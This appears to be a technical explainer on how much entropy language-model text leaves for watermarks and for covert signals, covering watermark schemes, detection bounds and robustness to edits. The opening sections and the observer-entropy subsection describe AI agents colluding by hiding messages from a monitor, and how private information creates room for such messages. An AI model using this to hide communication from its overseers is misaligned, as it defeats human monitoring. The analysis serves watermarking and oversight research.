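# Entropy limits on watermarks and covert signals in AI-generated text

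## What hidden signals are and how to measure the room for them

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at many points it has several acceptable ways to continue. For example, an email can open with "Thanks for your message" or "Thank you for writing". The software running the model chooses among the options at random, using probabilities that the model computes. A hidden signal is a pattern in these choices that ordinary readers do not notice but someone with the right key or prior understanding can recognise.

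A company that runs a model can use the choices the model makes as it writes to plant a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that later lets the company recognise the text as the model's work. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks and exchange messages with little supervision, could use the same kind of choices to pass each other information that their overseer never sees. Watermarks help people establish where a text came from, but covert messages could help agents collude. It is difficult to allow the watermarks while preventing the messages, because both rely on largely the same choices. Where a text leaves no choice, neither signal can be added this way. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the amount of choice in bits.

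### How a model picks the next word

Models work in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around a hundred thousand entries. The model takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end-of-text token. Many systems remove the unlikely tokens before each draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

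*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a language model as only the deterministic part of this process. The same prompt and preceding tokens always give the same probabilities, and all the randomness comes from drawing the next token. Because the provider controls the draw, it can watermark text without retraining the model by replacing truly random numbers with numbers that look random to anyone without a secret key.

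### Watermarks and covert messages

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) defines a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a secret key. The second uses the model and the key to write marked text. The third uses the key to detect whether a text carries the mark, without access to the model or the prompt. The detector should almost never flag text from other sources, and in the strictest schemes no efficient test should be able to distinguish marked output from ordinary output without the key.

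No scheme can meet these demands for every text. A model asked for the capital of France in one word will answer "Paris" practically every time, so a mark in that answer would have to change it, and the change would be noticeable. Christ and colleagues make this point for any prompt with a deterministic response, and Golowich and Moitra extend it to nearly deterministic models, which can produce only a small number of outputs.

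*Steganography* hides the existence of a message, while cryptography makes a message unreadable. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard example, the prisoners' problem, in 1983. Two accomplices are held in cells far apart and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages through his agents, but he reads every message and passes on only those that look innocent. The prisoners therefore need what Simmons called a subliminal channel, a way to communicate secretly in full view of the warden. Covert collusion between AI agents is the same problem, with two agents as the prisoners and a monitoring system as the warden.

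Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* explains that perfect concealment requires a prisoner to reproduce the probabilities of innocent messages exactly, and that nobody knows those probabilities for human writing. But a language model computes its own probabilities at every step. Once machine-written text is common, a prisoner can hide a message in text whose statistics exactly match those of innocent machine-written text.

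The other precursor is the confinement problem, which Lampson (1973) posed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* for computers that several users share. A customer gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program leaks none of it to the program's owner. The operating system can block the obvious leaks through files and messages, but the owner must also receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". One way to eliminate the leak is to let the customer determine what goes into the channel. A less demanding option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit the channel's capacity.

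Lampson reserved the term *covert channel* for media that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine, and he classed the bill as a legitimate channel. Later usage is looser, and *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies the term to the bill as well. An agent's everyday message is much like the bill, because it has to be let through and its form can vary somewhat. Schroeder de Witt also argues that limiting the number of bits need not limit the harm when agents can choose what to leak, which would make even single bits worth counting carefully.

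### Entropy, from one coin to a whole text

The *Shannon entropy* of a random choice is its average uncertainty. For a distribution D over outcomes x,

H(D) = −Σ D(x) log₂ D(x)

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, each contributing ½ bit, so one flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer can guess the result and usually be right. A coin with two heads has zero entropy because the result is certain. The same measure applies to a language model's choice of the next token, which has 1 bit of entropy if the model would write "big" or "large" with probability ½ each, and zero if only one token can follow.

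For a sequence of choices the entropies add up, provided that each is worked out in the light of the choices before it. This is the *chain rule*. For a text of n tokens Y₁ to Yₙ in reply to a prompt x,

H(Y₁…Yₙ | x) = H(Y₁ | x) + H(Y₂ | x, Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ | x, Y₁…Yₙ₋₁)

where each term is an average over the possible beginnings. Ten independent fair flips have 10 bits. Ten tokens may have far fewer, since the first word of a stock phrase often fixes all the others. The point at which the text stops is also a choice, and it counts. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, show that adding up the uncertainty at every step, with the end-of-text token among the options, gives the entropy of length and content together.

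The *sampling entropy* of the output is its entropy given everything in the model's context. It depends on the prompt and the model, and is an average over all the texts the model could have produced. A single text has an *empirical entropy*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text. Christ and colleagues describe it as the number of random bits used to draw the text, and its average over many draws equals the Shannon entropy.

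A text's empirical entropy can differ greatly from the sampling entropy. Suppose that a model answers a request half the time with the same one-line refusal and half the time with an essay whose wording has 200 bits of entropy. The sampling entropy is 1 + ½ × 200 = 101 bits, but the refusal has an empirical entropy of 1 bit and a typical essay has about 201. A watermark that works well on the essay therefore has almost no randomness to use in the refusal. This is why Christ and colleagues guarantee detection only for text with enough empirical entropy, not for prompts in general.

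#### Wording and meaning

Much of the uncertainty about a text is uncertainty about phrasing. *Semantic entropy* leaves phrasing aside and measures only the uncertainty about what the text will say. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 for questions with free-form answers: sample many answers, put those that mean the same in one group, and compute the entropy over the groups. If every text has one definite meaning, the chain rule splits the total neatly:

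entropy of the text = entropy of the meaning + entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed

The split matters because a reader who rewrites a message in other words changes the second term and keeps the first.

A token can have high entropy even when the choice barely affects the meaning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where a model assigns substantial probability to both "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in models' written-out reasoning, fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the argument, and many of the others vary only the phrasing or the details of a calculation. This figure doesn't estimate semantic entropy, because content includes more than planning, but it suggests that wording accounts for more of the entropy than meaning does.

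The share probably depends on training. Cheng and colleagues sampled a hundred replies to each prompt and measured differences in meaning by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Replies differed more in meaning where entropy per token was higher, and the slope was almost three times as steep for models with instruction tuning (training to follow requests) as for models without it. At a given entropy and length, though, the tuned models started from a lower level of variety. Tuning may remove variation in phrasing faster than variation in substance, but these results are correlations and don't establish the cause.

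#### What the model knew and what the observer knows

An overseer often sees only part of the model's input. *Entropy to the observer* is the uncertainty about the output for someone who sees only that part. Suppose an agent reads a private file that names one of sixteen suppliers, and always reports the name in the file. The sampling entropy of the report is zero because the file determines the answer. For an overseer who has not seen the file and considers all sixteen suppliers equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

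The relation between the two quantities is exact. Write X for the whole input, Z for the part that the observer sees, and Y for the text. Then

H(Y | Z) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | Z)

where the last term, the mutual information, is the amount that the text reveals about the unseen part of the input. It is never negative, so the entropy to the observer is at least as large as the sampling entropy.

A provider's watermark replaces the random draw used in sampling, so it can use only the sampling entropy. An agent can also hide a message by letting private information influence its wording. This does not require a random draw, and the limit is how much variation the overseer will accept as normal. A text with no room for a watermark can therefore still have room for a covert message.

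### How to measure it, and what goes wrong

Anyone who can run the model and read its probabilities can measure sampling entropy. The direct method computes −Σ p log₂ p over the full next-token distribution at every position and adds the results. Averaging this sum over many sampled texts gives an unbiased estimate of the total entropy. A second method, which needs less computation, adds up −log₂ p for only the tokens that were sampled, giving the empirical entropy of that text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the direct method for short outputs and the second for long ones. They justify the switch with a theorem that the per-token difference between the two sums shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. They also warn that a small number of samples misses the long tail of rare continuations, so a careless estimate comes out too low.

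Some errors are clerical. The entropy must be calculated from the probabilities the software samples from, after temperature and any truncation of unlikely tokens. Many papers use natural logarithms, and dividing their figures by 0.693 converts them to bits. Stopping every sample at a maximum length leaves out any entropy beyond that point.

Averages can mislead more seriously, because entropy is spread unevenly across tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672, which is about 1 bit if the logarithm is natural, at only a fifth. The high-entropy tokens were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones were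 word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total.

A text can average 0.25 bits of entropy per token even if almost no token has entropy near that value. For example, one token in every four could be a fair coin flip and the rest certain. About the same average can also come from slight doubt at every token, since a choice with odds of 96 to 4 has 0.24 bits. Over four hundred tokens, both texts have about the same total entropy, but a signalling scheme that handles even choices well may do badly with lopsided ones. Measurements should therefore include how entropy is distributed across positions as well as the total.

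#### One text, many token sequences

People and programs usually exchange text rather than tokens, and several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "Tokens" can be *Tok* + *ens* or *Tok* + *en* + *s*. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 ways to encode "Hello, world". In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), Geh, Zhang and colleagues report more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to encode their own abstract. They also prove that computing the exact probability of a text, summed over all its token sequences, is intractable in general.

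In practice the error is small, because nearly all the probability usually sits on the *canonical* sequence, the one that the standard tokenizer produces when it reads the text. One exception is the string "Hypnopaturist", for which Geh and colleagues found 99.48% of the probability on another sequence and 0.04% on the canonical one. Non-canonical sequences also become more common as outputs get longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English. By the chain rule, entropy over token sequences equals entropy over texts plus the remaining uncertainty about how the model split the text into tokens. Counting tokens therefore slightly overstates the room in the text itself, and that extra room is lost when the recipient gets only plain characters.

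Differences between tokenizers also distort comparisons of entropy per token between models. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that the total entropy of a text source is the same under any fixed tokenizer that allows exact recovery of the text. A tokenizer with longer tokens divides that total among fewer tokens, so the entropy per token is higher even though the source is the same. Bits per text or per character are safer units for comparing model families.

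#### Outsiders do not have the prompt

Someone who finds a text on the internet can run it through a language model and add up −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) calls this sum the code length, which is a different quantity from the entropy of the source that the text came from. On average, the code length is at least as large as that entropy, and any excess comes from differences between the model's probabilities and the source's.

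A missing prompt can make that excess very large. If a user pastes in an unpublished poem and asks for an exact copy, the model has almost no choice about what to write, so the sampling entropy of the reply is close to zero. An outsider who scores the poem without the prompt will measure hundreds of bits of surprise and may conclude that the text had plenty of room for a watermark. The provider's own detector has much the same problem. As Christ and colleagues observe, a detector that receives a student's essay will not receive the student's prompt, and without it the detector does not have the probabilities. If it finds no mark, it cannot determine from the text alone whether someone other than the model wrote the essay or the model had too little choice to leave a mark.

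### How much room current models leave

Cheng and colleagues offer the most useful measurements. They tested three families of open models, each in a *base* version, trained only to predict text, and an *instruct* version, trained further to follow requests. For each task, every model answered each of 100 prompts 100 times, sampling at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The table shows their results converted to average bits per token, with the base version before the arrow and the instruct version after it.

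| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.84 → 1.19 | 2.89 → 1.55 | 3.00 → 1.15 |
| Sentence completion | 2.25 → 0.75 | 2.75 → 1.21 | 3.14 → 0.83 |
| Mathematics | 0.30 → 0.23 | 1.84 → 0.82 | 2.19 → 0.21 |
| Code | 0.75 → 0.30 | 1.66 → 0.34 | 1.38 → 0.06 |

Instruction tuning lowers the entropy per token in every cell, and the kind of task matters about as much as the tuning. Tuned models have between 1.2 and 1.6 bits per token when writing a story, but only 0.06 to 0.34 when writing code. A typical program from the tuned Gemma model has roughly 400 tokens and about 23 bits in total, less than the first few sentences of a story from the same model. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) also reports low entropy for specialised code. Programs for one operation on graphics processors had a mean entropy of 0.05 to 0.12 per token, depending on the programming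 language, which is under 0.2 bits whether the logarithm used was natural or base 2.

Low entropy per token does not always mean low total entropy, because tuned models tend to write more. Gemma's stories had 29% more total entropy after tuning than before, about 1,290 bits against 1,000, although each token had far less. This helps with watermarking long prose but not short answers.

Yang and colleagues reach similar conclusions from other models. They express entropy per token as a *branching factor*, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences cuts its branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a reply, the cut can be tenfold, from 12 (3.6 bits) to 1.2 (about a quarter of a bit). In the Llama models they compared, this training mattered more than model size, model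 generation or prompt complexity. They suspect that the training mostly steers a model toward predictable kinds of text that the base model could already produce, because a few words in a tuned model's style were enough to make a base model's output much more predictable.

The two studies differ on how entropy changes over the course of a text. Yang and colleagues find that the branching factor usually falls in both base and tuned models, even after prompts of random characters. Cheng and colleagues see that decline in base models, but a steadier rate in tuned ones. The choice of models and tasks may explain the difference. In either case, scaling up the entropy of the first hundred tokens is a poor way to estimate the entropy of a long text. Unexpected information further complicates estimates for agents. When Yang and colleagues gave a model a surprising report from its environment in the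 middle of a task, the branching factor of the next step rose, though less so in heavily tuned models.

Human writing provides a rough comparison. Web text becomes more predictable as a model reads more of it, and from this trend Scheibner and colleagues infer that less than half a bit of entropy per character can remain once the context has established the general kind of text. At 4.8 characters per token, that is at most about 2.4 bits per token. The tuned models' stories fall well below this limit. Genre matters for human authors too, since poems were much less predictable than web pages or encyclopedia articles.

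All the models in the table have between 8 and 12 billion parameters, so they are small compared with the leading commercial systems of late 2026. The contrast between stories and code should hold for larger models because it comes from the tasks themselves (a program has to run), but the measured levels may differ. A provider who wants to know how much room its own model leaves for hidden signals has to measure that model on its users' prompts and with the settings it uses in practice.

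### Two example texts

Real distributions are irregular, so the arithmetic of hidden signals is easier to follow in texts where every choice is a fair coin flip. Texts A and B are made-up examples of this kind, with round numbers chosen for simplicity.

Text A is 400 tokens of prose. At 100 positions the model chooses independently between two equally likely tokens, and at the other 300 only one token is possible. The sampling entropy is 100 bits, and the model could have produced 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts. Each has an empirical entropy of exactly 100 bits, so the gap between the refusal and the essay cannot arise here. Of the 100 choices, 4 affect content, such as whether a report recommends Tuesday or Thursday, and 96 affect only wording. The semantic entropy is therefore 4 bits, which corresponds to 16 possible meanings, each of which can be worded in 2⁹⁶ ways.

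Text B is 400 tokens of code with 8 such choices, and the other 392 positions allow no choice. It therefore has 8 bits and 256 possible versions. One choice is about content, for example which of two valid methods the program uses, and the other 7 are about details such as variable names.

| | Text A (prose) | Text B (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 400 | 400 |
| Fair two-way choices | 100 | 8 |
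| Sampling entropy | 100 bits | 8 bits |
| Choices about content | 4 | 1 |
| Choices about wording | 96 | 7 |
| Average per token | 0.25 bits | 0.02 bits |

Both texts have less entropy than the average for their kind. At the rates that Cheng and colleagues measured for tuned models, 400 tokens of story would have between 460 and 620 bits, and 400 tokens of code between about 23 and 140. Text A's entropy is closer to that of a tuned model's mathematics than to that of its fiction, and text B's is lower than even that of the tuned Gemma model's code. Results for the two texts therefore tend to underestimate the room for hidden signals. The ratio of 96 wording choices to 4 content choices is also assumed rather than measured.

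These figures hold for someone who knows the whole prompt. Suppose instead that a private instruction fixes the 4 content choices in text A, and that the overseer has not seen the instruction and thinks each option equally likely. The sampling entropy drops to 96 bits because the model now draws only the wording at random, but the text still has 100 bits of entropy for the overseer.

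## How much text a watermark needs

A watermark detector takes a text and a secret key, computes a score for each token, and reports a watermark when the total is higher than chance would explain. A token adds evidence only where the model had a choice that the key could influence, so the text's entropy limits what any detector can achieve. Detectors used in practice fall far short of that limit, mostly because they have no information about which tokens involved such a choice.

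At each step, the best-known schemes feed the key and the last few tokens into a *pseudorandom function*, which produces random-looking numbers but always gives the same numbers for the same input. The detector can therefore recompute them from the text and the key. The schemes differ in how these numbers affect the choice of token.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the random numbers to split the vocabulary into a new green list and red list at each position. In the "hard" version, the model may write only green tokens. A person writing without the lists picks a green token about half the time, so a run of 16 green tokens is strong evidence of a watermark. But the hard rule damages text where the model has little choice of next token. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and the rule would forbid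 it half the time.

The "soft" version adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token before the softmax. This changes little when one token is far ahead of the rest, and a lot when several are close. The detector counts the green tokens G in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the average for unmarked text. A threshold of z = 4 gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

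The boost's effect depends on entropy. Suppose γ = ½ and δ = 2. A forced token (one with probability 1) is green half the time, as in unmarked text. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, both are green a quarter of the time and both are red a quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases, one is green and one is red, and the boost raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%, so the model writes a green token 69% of the time across all these two-token choices.

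For general distributions, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the room for the mark by *spike entropy*,

S(p) = Σ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ)

where γ and δ determine the constant c. Like Shannon entropy, it is lowest when all the probability sits on one token and highest when the probability is even. They prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least a constant times T times the average spike entropy. With γ = ½ and δ = 2, this guarantees 50% green for forced tokens, which is no signal, and 64% for fair choices, a little below the true 69%.

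In one test, the model OPT-1.3B wrote 200-token continuations of news-like text. The theorem gave a lower bound of 142 green tokens at the average spike entropy. The texts averaged 159.5, and the threshold for detection was about 128. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, including all of those in the three quarters with the highest spike entropy. The texts it missed were typically memorised passages that the model was reproducing.

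The boost also distorts the model's output. If a token has a probability of 4% and its only rival has 96%, the boost makes the less likely token appear about 8% of the time, averaged over the random lists. A provider may not want its model to make unlikely choices twice as often.

### Aaronson's keyed sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to avoid this. According to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), OpenAI implemented his scheme internally. For every candidate token v, the pseudorandom function returns a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. The software then writes the token with the largest value of

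Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the model's probability for that token. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which pushes its value towards zero, so it wins only if its R is very close to 1.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chance that a token wins is exactly its probability. −ln(Rᵥ)/pᵥ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵥ, and picking the largest Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ) is the same as picking the event that happens first. Since the rates add up to 1, token v comes first with probability pᵥ.

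The detector looks up the number R for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text R is uniform between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. The total follows a known distribution, the gamma distribution, so the provider can set the false-positive rate exactly. In marked text the winning numbers tend to be high. If the chosen token had probability p, its average score is the harmonic number of 1/p:

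- a forced token scores 1;
- a fair choice between two tokens scores 1 + ½ = 1.5;
- a fair choice among four scores 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼, or about 2.08.

When only one token is possible, it is chosen whatever its random number is, so its expected score is the same as in unmarked text. The expected total for a marked text of T tokens is at least T + (π²/6 − 1) times the entropy in natural units, a bound restated in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026). Each bit of entropy therefore adds at least about 0.45 to the expected score.

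### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, holds a knockout tournament among candidate tokens. With one layer, the software draws two candidates from the model's ordinary distribution, and the pseudorandom function gives each token a bit. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. With more layers, the winners meet other winners, with new bits at each layer.

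When only one token is possible, both candidates are that token, and its bit is 1 with probability 50%. With a fair choice between two tokens, the candidates differ half the time. When they differ, the winner's bit is 1 with probability 75%, because it is 0 only if both candidates' bits are 0. When they are the same, the probability is 50%, so the overall probability is 62.5%. For any distribution, the probability that the winning bit in this layer is 1 exceeds 50% by a quarter of the probability that two independent draws from the model differ.

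Each layer leaves less uncertainty for the next, because tokens that won earlier matches make up more of the remaining candidates. For the fair choice, the winning bit in the second layer is 1 about 61% of the time. Sander and colleagues therefore give early layers more weight when they add up the bits in their tests of the scheme, then convert the total into a z-score.

### Why a fixed answer cannot carry a mark

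Aaronson's scheme and the tournament are *distortion-free* at each token, meaning that every token keeps the probability the model gave it when averaged over all keys. No distortion-free scheme can mark a deterministic output, such as the answer "Paris", because the model writes the same words whatever the key is. The detector therefore flags the model's copy at the false-positive rate, exactly as often as it would flag the same words from a person.

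*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) states that any such watermark has zero statistical power. For single tokens, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* that if only one token is possible, no detector does better than chance at deciding whether a mark is present.

### The lowest possible miss rate

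Between a fixed answer and a long story there is a precise limit. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, derive it for watermarks that carry one of m possible messages, such as a user's identifier. Setting m = 1 covers a watermark that only marks the text. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x, and a the false-positive rate. Without distortion, the lowest achievable miss rate is

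Σₓ max(Q(x) − a/m, 0)

where a miss includes reading the wrong message. The result assumes that neither the text alone nor the key alone reveals anything about the message, and that the false-positive rate holds for unmarked text from any source.

The case of a single message shows why no scheme can do better. A person might happen to write any given text x, so at most a share a of all keys may flag it. The probability that the model writes x and the key flags it is then at most a. If Q(x) is larger than a, the model must write x undetected with a probability of at least Q(x) − a. With m messages, the keys that flag x must be divided among them, so the average share for each message is at most a/m. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proved the formula for one message. Later, He and colleagues extended it to many messages and constructed schemes that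 reach the limit exactly if the detector may randomise its decisions, and nearly reach it if it may not.

A fixed answer has Q(x) = 1, so the miss rate is at least 1 − a. The model that either refuses in one line or writes a varied essay has 101 bits of sampling entropy, but the refusal alone has a probability of ½, so every distortion-free scheme misses at least 49% of the outputs at a 1% false-positive rate.

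#### The price in fair choices

If the model makes k independent fair choices, it can write 2ᵏ texts, each with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The lowest miss rate becomes

2ᵏ × max(2⁻ᵏ − a/m, 0) = max(1 − a·2ᵏ/m, 0)

This is zero when a·2ᵏ is at least m, or

k ≥ log₂(m) + log₂(1/a)

A simple construction illustrates the inequality. The key determines a random set of m of the 2ᵏ texts, one for each message, and the model writes the text for its message. The detector recognises all m texts. A text from someone else matches one of them with probability at most m/2ᵏ, which must be no more than a.

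Detection alone at a 1% false-positive rate requires log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, so seven choices between two equally likely options are enough. A rate of 0.1% requires about 10 bits, and one in a million requires about 20. Identifying one of about a million users takes another 20 bits in each case.

By this standard, text A, with its 100 fair choices, could carry a 93-bit message at a 1% false-positive rate without any misses. Text B, with 8 fair choices, could carry a one-bit message at the same rate, also without any misses. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, even the best scheme would catch only about 26% of text B's marked copies.

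Changing the distribution of the model's texts can make a watermark easier to detect. If the provider lets this distribution shift by an amount d, measured as total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any set of texts), the miss rate can fall by up to d. For a fixed answer at a 1% false-positive rate, a shift of 10% reduces the lowest miss rate from 99% to 89%, but the model then has to write something other than the fixed answer in a tenth of cases.

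### Why practical detectors need more text

The best possible scheme catches every marked copy of both example texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Aaronson's detector does much worse. Unmarked texts of 400 tokens score 400 on average with a standard deviation of 20, so by a normal approximation the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about 446.5. Marked copies of text A average

300 × 1 + 100 × 1.5 = 450

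with a standard deviation of 20.6, and the detector catches about 57% of them. Marked copies of text B average only 404, and it catches about 2%, barely more than the 1% of unmarked texts it flags by mistake. The soft green list with δ = 2 would catch about a third of the copies of text A, and it distorts the text as well.

Much of the loss comes from the forced tokens. In text A they add no signal but account for about three quarters of the random variation. A detector given the positions of A's 100 free tokens could score only those. Unmarked text would then average 100, the threshold would be about 123, and marked copies would average 150, so the detector would catch about 99% of them.

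Giving the detector a list of the free positions in text B would raise detection only to about 11%, because Aaronson's score uses only part of the evidence in each choice. A detector with the model, the prompt and the key could do better by rerunning the keyed sampling and checking whether it produces the same text. Every marked copy of B would pass this test, and any other text would pass with a probability of at most 1 in 256. Tsur and colleagues also point out that a detector with the token probabilities, which ordinary detectors lack, could use a standard likelihood-ratio test. This test compares how probable the text is with and without the mark.

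#### The inverse square of entropy

Suppose a share f of the tokens are fair choices between two options and the rest are forced, so f is also the entropy per token in bits. Over n tokens, the watermark raises Aaronson's score by 0.5·f·n on average, while random variation in the score is about √n. The watermark is detectable only when 0.5·f·n is several times √n, so the number of tokens needed is proportional to 1/f². Halving the entropy per token therefore quadruples the text needed.

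With a list of the free positions, only the number of free tokens, f·n, matters, so the length needed grows with 1/f instead. The table gives the approximate number of tokens needed to catch 99% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, for texts with the same density of fair choices as A and B.

| | One fair choice in 4 tokens (as in A) | One fair choice in 50 tokens (as in B) |
|---|---|---|
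| Aaronson's score, all tokens | 1,430 | 217,000 |
| Aaronson's score, free tokens only | 390 | 4,900 |
| Best possible scheme | 28 | 350 |

A program with as little entropy per token as text B would have to be longer than most novels for Aaronson's detector to recognise it reliably.

*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that the inverse-square relationship extends beyond Aaronson's score to any detector that adds up token scores for which very large values are extremely rare, including SynthID-Text's. The average signal from such a score is at most a constant times the entropy, while the noise grows with √n.

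Lattimore proposes a score that can take much larger values. It helps when every token is slightly uncertain, such as a 96 to 4 split between two options. The model then occasionally writes an unlikely token, which happens only when that token's number R is very close to 1, and the new score gives these cases more weight. The length needed then grows roughly with the inverse of the entropy, which is close to the optimum that Huang and colleagues had established for tokens drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

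The new score does not remove the inverse square for text like A, which has a few fair choices among forced tokens. Lattimore also proves that, for simplified texts with independent tokens, no scheme that marks token by token without distortion can avoid the inverse square if the detector has no information about the model. In brief tests on real language, the new detector did slightly worse than Aaronson's, so the theoretical gains have not yet carried over to practice.

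#### What entropy weighting recovers

A detector without the original model can estimate which tokens were free. Sander and colleagues run the text through a second language model and weight each token's score between 0.1 and 1, depending on how uncertain the second model was at that position. If the estimates were perfect, the forced tokens in text A would get a weight of 0.1 and the fair choices a weight of 1. The detection rate would then be about 99%, the same as if the detector had a list of the free positions.

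Real estimates are less accurate, but they still help a great deal. Sander and colleagues tested 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and measured how often unmarked text would score as high as the median marked answer. The rate was about 1 in 63,000 without weights, 1 in 1.6 million with weights from a compressed model of 0.8 billion parameters, and 1 in 160 million with weights from Qwen3.5-27B itself. The small model needed 1.4 GB of memory and the large one about 50 GB, so the small one is more practical for checking many texts.

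The weights do not cause extra false accusations as long as the provider recalculates the threshold to match them. They depend on the text but not on the key, so in unmarked text they are unrelated to the scores. Sander and colleagues confirmed this on a million Wikipedia passages. Bad estimates, such as those for a poem copied from an unseen prompt, only make the detector less sensitive.

### Undetectable watermarks

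A distortion-free watermark can still be noticeable. In Aaronson's original scheme, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, so a user who asked twice would notice. If a few words recur within an answer, the same random numbers recur, and the model may get stuck in a loop. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys, which makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

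The strictest standard is for a watermark to be *undetectable*, which means it must withstand all efficient tests, even those that use many chosen prompts. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that every undetectable scheme is distortion-free, and classifies both the green list and Aaronson's scheme as detectable.

Christ and colleagues make their watermark undetectable by delaying it. Their software first writes with ordinary randomness and tracks the empirical entropy. Once the opening is so improbable that it will almost certainly never occur again, the software combines it with the key to generate the random numbers for the rest of the text. Those numbers therefore almost certainly never repeat. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible position.

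This method uses up entropy before it starts marking the text. If a provider set the threshold at 128 bits, a common security level in cryptography, text A would end before it received any mark. The guarantee of detection extends to any unedited stretch with enough empirical entropy. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the amount required depends on the length of the stretch. The reason is again noise, which makes a fixed amount of entropy harder to find when it is spread over more tokens.

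### What it costs to survive edits

People edit text before they publish it, sometimes to remove a watermark. A watermark that survives edits needs more entropy because the detector has to recognise many altered versions of each marked text, and each additional version it accepts raises the false-positive rate.

Suppose an editor may switch up to d of the 100 fair choices in text A to the other option, and the detector must never miss. The detector must then flag every version within d switches of the one the model wrote. For d = 37, these versions make up about 0.6% of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, and for d = 38 slightly more than 1%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best possible mark in text A can therefore survive 37 switches. In text B, a mark cannot survive even one, because the marked version and its 8 neighbours already make up 9 of the 256 possible texts, or 3.5%. Huang and colleagues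 give a general method for calculating these limits for any set of permitted edits.

Practical schemes tolerate less editing. In Aaronson's scheme, the random numbers for each token depend on the few tokens before it, so replacing one token also spoils the scores of the next few. If the scheme looks back three tokens and someone replaces a random tenth of the tokens in text A, only about 66% of the positions keep their signal, and the detection rate falls from 57% to about 25%. Paraphrasing lowers it further because it changes many more words.

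#### Pseudorandom codes

Edits remove undetectable watermarks more easily. Christ and colleagues' scheme needs a long unedited stretch of text, and scattered changes to even a small constant fraction of the words can leave no stretch long enough. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) addresses this problem with *pseudorandom codes*. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can recover it after some of the bits have changed. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose codewords look like random coin flips to anyone without the key. The provider can therefore choose tokens using the bits of a codeword instead of true randomness, and a key holder can recognise the codeword even if many bits are wrong.

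When the model has no choice of token, the token matches the code only by chance. These forced tokens cause errors in the codeword, much as edits do, so low-entropy text uses up much of the code's error tolerance before anyone edits it.

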